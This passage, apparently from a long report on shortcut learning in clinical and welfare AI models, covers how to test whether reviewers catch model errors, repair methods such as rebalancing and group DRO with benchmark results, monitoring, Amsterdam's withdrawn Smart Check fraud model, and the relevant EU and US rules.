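1. **Collect realistic errors.** The best source is the hospital's own stratified tests and edited images, because these show how the model actually fails. The set should include errors from suspected shortcuts as well as obvious slips, such as a report on the wrong lung.
2. **Check that each error is detectable.** Independent experts should agree that the output is wrong, using only the information reviewers will have. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which put safe and unsafe AI advice into simulated sepsis cases, doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings.
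3. **Prepare three versions of each case.** One has the right output, one has the wrong output and one has no output. Each reviewer sees only one version, chosen at random, so that differences between the versions are not due to some cases being harder.
4. **Keep the conditions normal.** Reviewers should use the usual screen and have the usual time. They can know that tests take place, but not which outputs are wrong. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons given for insulin doses and did not warn the clinicians. Past or simulated cases avoid any risk to current patients.
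5. **Score the decisions blind.** The people who mark the answers should not know which version a reviewer saw. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the 2025 chatbot trial, describes blinded marking with a scale designed to detect uncritical acceptance of errors.

Testing reviewers on the same cases without any AI output helps show why they miss errors. If they get a case right 80% of the time unaided but 50% of the time after seeing a wrong output, the output is misleading them. If they get it right 50% of the time either way, they lack the skill or information to judge it, and telling them to be more sceptical won't help.

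The proportion of errors also affects the result. Half of the recommendations shown to the exposed physicians in the chatbot trials were wrong, and so were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study. Staff who see errors in half their cases may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. A test with 5% errors is more realistic but needs many more cases, so a hospital could spread it over several months of routine work.

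Here are invented results for a test with 300 decisions:

| Output shown | Decisions | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 240 | Wrongly overruled 12 (5%) |
| Wrong, obvious slip | 30 | Caught 27 (90%) |
| Wrong, caused by a shortcut | 30 | Caught 9 (30%) |

The reviewers caught 36 of the 60 errors, or 60%, but that figure depends on how many errors of each kind the testers planted. Suppose that in daily use the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 45 of them come from the shortcut. Reviewers would catch about 18 of the 50 errors and miss 32. They would also wrongly overrule about 48 of the 950 correct outputs. Even if reviewers replaced every error they caught with the right answer, the hospital would end up with about 80 wrong decisions, compared with 50 from the model alone.

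Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%. Both ranges assume that the decisions are independent, and they should be wider if a few reviewers made most of the decisions. Even reviewers who catch all 20 errors in a test could still miss about one in seven overall.

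The hospital should decide before the test how many missed errors it can accept, and set a separate limit for errors that could kill someone. Afterwards, it should show reviewers which outputs were wrong and ask those who accepted them what they had checked. Their answers may reveal a practical obstacle, such as an earlier scan that takes five minutes to open. The hospital should repeat the test with new cases after a few months, because reviewers who have watched the model succeed hundreds of times may check it less carefully.

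## Repairing, restricting or withdrawing the model

When reviewers miss the errors a shortcut causes, the institution has to change the model or how staff use it. Repair is worth trying if someone has recorded the clue the model relies on and can find enough cases in which that clue leads to the wrong answer. Without such cases, nobody can tell whether the repair worked. Restricting the model to certain uses is safer when staff can check an output before acting on it. Withdrawal is the right choice if the model was trained to predict the wrong label or does no better than the process it replaced.

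### How the repairs work

The most direct repair is to collect new cases that break the association, such as X-rays of healthy people from the hospital that had mostly supplied sick ones. If that is too slow or costly, a developer can *rebalance* the existing data by using rare combinations more often in training. Suppose 1,000 X-rays consist of 475 men with fluid around the lungs, 475 women without it, 25 women with it and 25 men without it. If the developer uses each of the 50 images in the two smaller groups 19 times as often as the others, sex no longer helps to predict fluid. But those 50 images contain no more information than before, and a network may memorise them.

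*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) changes what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases. Group DRO divides the cases into groups, such as the four combinations of sex and fluid, and chooses the model *h* that minimises

max{*R*₁(*h*), *R*₂(*h*), …, *R*ₖ(*h*)}

where *R*₁(*h*) is the average loss in the first group, and so on. Only the worst-served group counts at any moment. Suppose a clue is right for 950 patients and wrong for 50. One model errs on 4% of the first group and 60% of the second, which is 6.8% overall. Another errs on 8% and 14%, or 8.3% overall. If the loss is the error rate, ordinary training prefers the first model and group DRO prefers the second.

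Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) protects only the groups that somebody has named. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any division of a population into groups includes at least one group for which the following holds. If that group is omitted, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or group DRO has a solution that serves the omitted group worse than ordinary training does. They stress that this does not mean every omitted group suffers.

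One repair method doesn't need to know which group each case belongs to. It gives more weight to cases where the model assigned a low probability to the right answer, looks for what those cases have in common inside the network, and makes a small correction there. Used this way, it raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 72.1% to 78.2% on a set of intensive care records, but by only 0.9 percentage points on records of heart patients. Some older methods did much worse than ordinary training on the heart records. Any method that concentrates on a model's errors also risks concentrating on mislabeled cases.

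A quicker repair retrains only the *last layer*. The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines them in a weighted sum to give a score. The developer keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits new weights on a small set of images, balanced so that features that follow the clue no longer help. This can work only if the earlier layers have already learned to pick up real signs of disease.

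*Feature separation* changes the earlier layers as well. The developer splits the features into a part *z*₁, which predicts the disease, and a part *z*₂, which predicts the clue. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ*D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

where *D* measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and λ sets how much that matters. A related method, *adversarial training*, uses a single set of features and rewards the network for making the clue hard to predict from them.

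### What the benchmarks found

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these separation methods with rebalancing. In their chest X-ray task, 95% of the training images showed either a man with fluid around the lungs or a woman without it. They tested the networks on an ordinary set of patients and on a reversed set, in which 95% of the images showed the opposite combinations. In a second task, they added an artificial noise pattern to eye scans and linked it to drusen, deposits under the retina. These are the AUROCs:

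| Training method | X-rays, ordinary test | X-rays, reversed test | Eye scans, reversed test | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 minutes |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 minutes |
| The same, with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 minutes |
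| Separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 minutes |

*Distance correlation* and *mutual information* are two ways of calculating *D*. Müller and Berens conclude that rebalancing combined with separation works best. That holds for the eye scans, but on the X-rays the combination beat plain rebalancing by only 0.01, less than the 0.04 or 0.05 by which each figure varied between training runs. For a real clue such as sex, a developer should therefore try rebalancing first. Rebalancing also improved accuracy on the ordinary patients.

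After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still guess the patient's sex from the disease features 67% of the time, compared with 54% after the combined method. The difference hardly affected the diagnoses. A network can carry information about a clue without relying on it much, as with the imaging devices that Bender and colleagues studied.

The benchmark covers one known clue with a very strong link to the disease. With weaker links, the repairs often made little difference, because ordinary training relied on the clue less. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell younger from older people by brain scans, using data where age group was strongly linked to two clues, sex and the study that supplied the scan. Ordinary training gave 96.3% accuracy while those links held and 27.2% when they reversed. On the reversed set, rebalancing gave 81.9% and their separation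 method 82.8%. On a set with no links, rebalancing did better, at 87.3% against 82.6%. But rebalancing more than tripled the number of training samples, and both methods need someone to name the clues in advance.

### Choosing a repaired model without enough counterexamples

Every repair has settings, such as λ, which a developer normally picks by trying several and comparing the results on validation data. Delzer and Bender tested this method when data are scarce and the shortcut is as strong in the validation data as in the training data, conditions they consider realistic for medicine. They found that these conditions made the choice of model unreliable.

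If 5% of 200 validation images break the pattern, there are only 10 counterexamples, perhaps five for each combination. A single image then changes a group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so a setting may look best only by chance. The problem is worse without group labels, because the developer sees only average accuracy, which favours the shortcut whenever the clue is right for most cases. SpRAy, which sorts attribution maps into groups, is little help in supplying these labels when counterexamples are this rare.

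Of the five repairs in the study, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* was the most consistent, and the only one that did not need group labels. It edits images slightly so that the model's answer changes, then trains the model on the edited images to break the spurious association. Bender helped develop this method, so a comparison by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence. Whichever repair a developer chooses, a limited budget should go first to collecting more counterexamples for validation and testing.

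### An agent that looks for suspect features

Rebalancing is impossible when the training data contain no counterexamples. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built such a dataset using chest drains, which had misled earlier models for detecting collapsed lungs. Half of the 1,152 training X-rays showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half showed neither.

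They repaired the model in these steps:

1. Software broke down an existing X-ray network's internal activity into 12,288 features, and the researchers kept the 120 that best separated the two halves.
2. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, looked at what each feature responded to and scored how likely it was to be spurious. It had no labels showing which images contained drains. One version of the instructions asked about tubes and lines, and another about anything that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung.
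3. The researchers used the most suspect features to sort another 600 X-rays by how strongly they showed the clue. The average difference between the two ends gave a direction *v* in the network's internal description *z* of an image.
4. They trained the last layer again with a penalty for relying on that direction.

In its simplest form, the new loss was

diagnostic loss + λ × average of (∇*s*(*z*) · *v*)²

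where *s* is the model's score. The term in brackets is how fast the score changes as the description moves towards "more drain", so training pushes that rate towards zero. The network can still represent the drain, but its score should no longer depend on it. The researchers also extended the penalty to several directions at once, since drains vary in position and the agent had found other clues, including heart-monitor leads and text at the edge of the image.

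The model with ordinary training correctly diagnosed 33.3% of patients in the worst-served group. Training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%, and the best versions of the new method matched or exceeded that. These are poor results for a yes-or-no diagnosis, where guessing gives 50%. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so a measured accuracy of 56% is consistent with a true accuracy of about 37% to 73%.

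The method also used more human labelling than its description as "autonomous" suggests. The 600 X-rays came from a pool balanced by drain and diagnosis, and the researchers chose the settings by accuracy in the worst-performing group, which required knowing which patients had a drain. The work shows that a language model can propose plausible clues for people to check, but it is weaker evidence that a hospital could repair a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

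Fel and colleagues also found that a repair can make the tool used to check it unreliable. In photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, penalizing one fixed direction led the network to encode the background in another, so they had to recalculate the direction regularly. After a different method had supposedly erased the background from one layer, a simple detector did little better than guessing there, but a more flexible one still detected the background with an AUROC above 0.98. The developer should therefore judge a repair by how the model performs on cases where the clue misleads. The developer should also search again for other clues, since the networks that predicted diet from knee X-rays switched to new clues when they lost old ones.

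### When the clue is also evidence

Removing a clue makes a model worse if the clue carries real information. Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones wherever doctors use the model, and a shadow on a scan is four times as common in people with the disease. An older patient with the shadow has a 50% chance of being ill, and a younger one has a 17% chance. If the two age groups are the same size, a model that could not use age would give both patients about 36%. It would underestimate the risk for older patients and lead to needless tests for younger ones.

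The developer should find out why the clue predicts the outcome. If it does so only because of how someone assembled the data, as with a hospital's marker, the developer can remove it. A clue that reflects the disease itself, as tumour grade may for some mutations, is worth keeping if it still predicts the outcome where doctors will use the model. Many clues do both. Age, for example, affects the risk of disease but can also determine which scanner is used. One option in that case is to train the image model on balanced data, then add age back in a separate, readable formula, using rates from the hospital's own patients.

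After any rebalancing, a model's probabilities need adjusting to the local rate of the outcome it predicts before anyone sets a threshold. For example, a model trained on data in which half the patients are ill will overestimate risk where few are.

### Restricting what the model can decide

A hospital can use a flawed model safely for some purposes if a reliable test follows, but the test can correct errors only for the patients who receive it. In the earlier invented example, a model for microsatellite instability (MSI) flags 125 of 1,000 patients, 75 of whom have it, and misses another 75. If the hospital tests only the flagged patients, the test will rule out MSI in the 50 false positives, but the 75 missed patients may never get the right drug. If the hospital instead tests everyone and uses the model only to decide who goes first, it will find all 150 patients with MSI. The model still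 helps, since 60% of the first 125 results will be positive, compared with 9% of the rest.

A hospital that can't afford to test everyone should at least test a random sample of the patients the model doesn't flag. Testing 100 of the 875 unflagged patients would find about nine cases of MSI, enough to show that the model misses many.

*Abstention* means the model gives no answer for some cases and passes them to a person. It usually abstains when its highest predicted probability is below a threshold. This is a weak defence against shortcuts, because a misleading clue can make a model confident. A better rule uses what the tests have shown. The software can refuse images from an unfamiliar scanner, or run the model twice, once with the suspected clue visible and once with it masked, and abstain if the answers differ.

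A confidence threshold also needs evidence that the model's probabilities match how often it is right, and developers rarely supply it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images. Only 10 (1.4%) reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty, and 173 (24.5%) had independent external validation.

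In a *silent trial*, the model runs on real incoming cases and the institution records its outputs, but staff don't see them. The model's advice therefore can't affect the outcomes, which makes them much easier to interpret. The trial also shows how many alerts staff would get. It should run until it includes enough cases where the suspected clue misleads, and someone has to establish the truth for unflagged cases as well as flagged ones. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the model, so a hospital still needs the tests of reviewers and, for decisions about care, a randomised comparison.

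### Signs that an association has changed

A model that has passed every test can still become unsafe if the conditions in which it is used change. Suppose a pneumonia model has learned that patients X-rayed with portable scanners are more likely to have pneumonia. When the developer trained it, these patients made up a fifth of the total, and 40% of them had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the others. The hospital then starts using portable scanners for routine checks. Portable scanners now produce half of all images, and only 15% of the patients they scan have pneumonia.

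If the model relies on the scanner alone, its average predicted risk rises from 16% to 25%, while the true rate falls from 16% to 12.5%. The hospital can see the growing share of portable images and the rising scores within days, without waiting for diagnoses. Once diagnoses arrive, it can compare predicted and observed rates for each scanner, and for the portable ones it will find a predicted rate of 40% and an observed rate of 15%. The overall AUROC may take longer to show a clear change, and it would not identify the cause. To monitor the model, the hospital therefore has to record the suspected clues for every case and report results by clue.

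Outcomes become harder to interpret once staff act on the model's advice. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and doctors prevent 20 of those cases. The records then show sepsis in 20 of the 100 flagged patients. They would show the same if treatment had no effect and a failing shortcut had led the model to flag only 20 patients who would develop sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that AUROC has the same ambiguity. Retraining on these records would also teach the model that such patients are at low risk, as happened with asthma in the Pittsburgh data.

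To tell the two explanations apart, the hospital needs some patients whose care the model did not influence. It can run the model on wards that have not adopted it, without showing staff the alerts, or choose at random which wards see them. An agency that investigates people can use random checks for the same purpose.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam tried most of these measures. In 2019, the city began to design Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications officials should investigate. Caseworkers had been using their own judgement to do this. The city knew of earlier Dutch failures, and wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city forecast that the model would save €2.4 million a year and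 keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model was readable and used 15 inputs, such as assets and past benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes two weaknesses in these data, which resemble those in Rotterdam. The label "investigation worthy" depended on officials' subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases had this label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

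The city first ran what amounted to a silent trial. It applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
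| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

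To repair the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases labelled worthy of investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to everyone else. It did the reverse for the remaining cases. This nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the chosen measure.

Other gaps grew, including the one on the last measure in the table. Cutting wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants from 17.7% to 13.7%, while keeping all the correct flags, would by itself have widened that gap from 6 percentage points to 12. Of the flagged non-Dutch applicants, 27.9% would have been wrongly flagged, compared with 39.6% of the flagged Dutch applicants. The reweighted model also treated parents worse relative to other applicants. The city had not checked for that, so parents were in the position of the omitted group in Gourabathina and colleagues'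 proof.

In the city's internal tests before the live trial, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, is marked "Out of use" but still includes the city's statement that the model could judge applications better than a staff member. The entry also describes the safeguards, which included training against automation bias and having three different employees check, investigate and decide each flagged case.

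In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and this time the results could affect the applicants. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be correct. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

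A threshold that was too low would plausibly explain the extra investigations. The city investigated anyone who scored above 0.56, but the scores reflected training data in which over half the cases were positive. If about 7% of real applications needed investigation and they otherwise resembled the training data, an application that scored 0.56 would have roughly a 9% chance of needing it. Lighthouse agrees that the threshold was probably too low and says that the city could easily have raised it.

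Nobody has explained the reversed bias, though chance may account for some of it. If half of the applicants were women and about a fifth of all applicants were wrongly flagged, a 22% gap would be close to the smallest that one could distinguish from chance in 1,600 cases. The trial's design also makes the comparison with caseworkers uncertain. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could compare it only with earlier figures, but the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model.

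The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. Its project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing but accepted that the city could not rule out discrimination by the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

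Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. He has a point, since withdrawing the model did not make the process fair. But the city had introduced the model to reduce investigations and improve their accuracy, and the model had done neither, so there was little reason to expose more applicants to a bias that nobody could explain. If the model had halved needless investigations, the case for raising the threshold and running another silent trial would have been strong.

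A council that represents welfare recipients had called on the city to stop much earlier, in 2022, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination by algorithms is almost impossible, partly because people can establish it only after it has happened. Amsterdam's silent trial caught one bias before it affected anyone, but the repaired model's new bias appeared only when the model judged real applicants.

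### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classifies many AI systems in medical devices as high-risk, along with systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for benefits. In 2026, the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as benefits and policing, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

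Three of these duties are relevant to shortcuts. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting where the system will be used, and requires developers to look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes being aware of automation bias and being able to override or stop the system. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and the instructions must state the accuracy.

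None of these articles explicitly requires evidence that a model does not rely on a shortcut. A developer could test on representative data from several hospitals and truthfully report a high AUROC that came partly from the model telling the hospitals apart. A regulator could still treat a harmful shortcut as a bias or a lack of robustness, so the articles' effect on shortcuts will depend largely on the technical standards and on enforcement.

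In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it reads medical images. Most makers get permission to sell such a product by showing that it is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. For some products, federal rules come closer than the AI Act to requiring a test for shortcuts. Section 892.2090 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers radiology software that detects and diagnoses suspicious lesions. It requires the maker's test data to include enough cases to estimate performance separately in important subsets, such as those defined by clinically relevant confounders or by how the images were acquired.

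That is a stratified test, though it can cover only confounders that somebody has identified and recorded. The rule does not require the maker to change the clue, or to test the model where the clue's association reverses. Federal law also exempts some software that advises clinicians without analysing images, if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A hospital that buys exempt software may therefore have to write its own tests into the contract.
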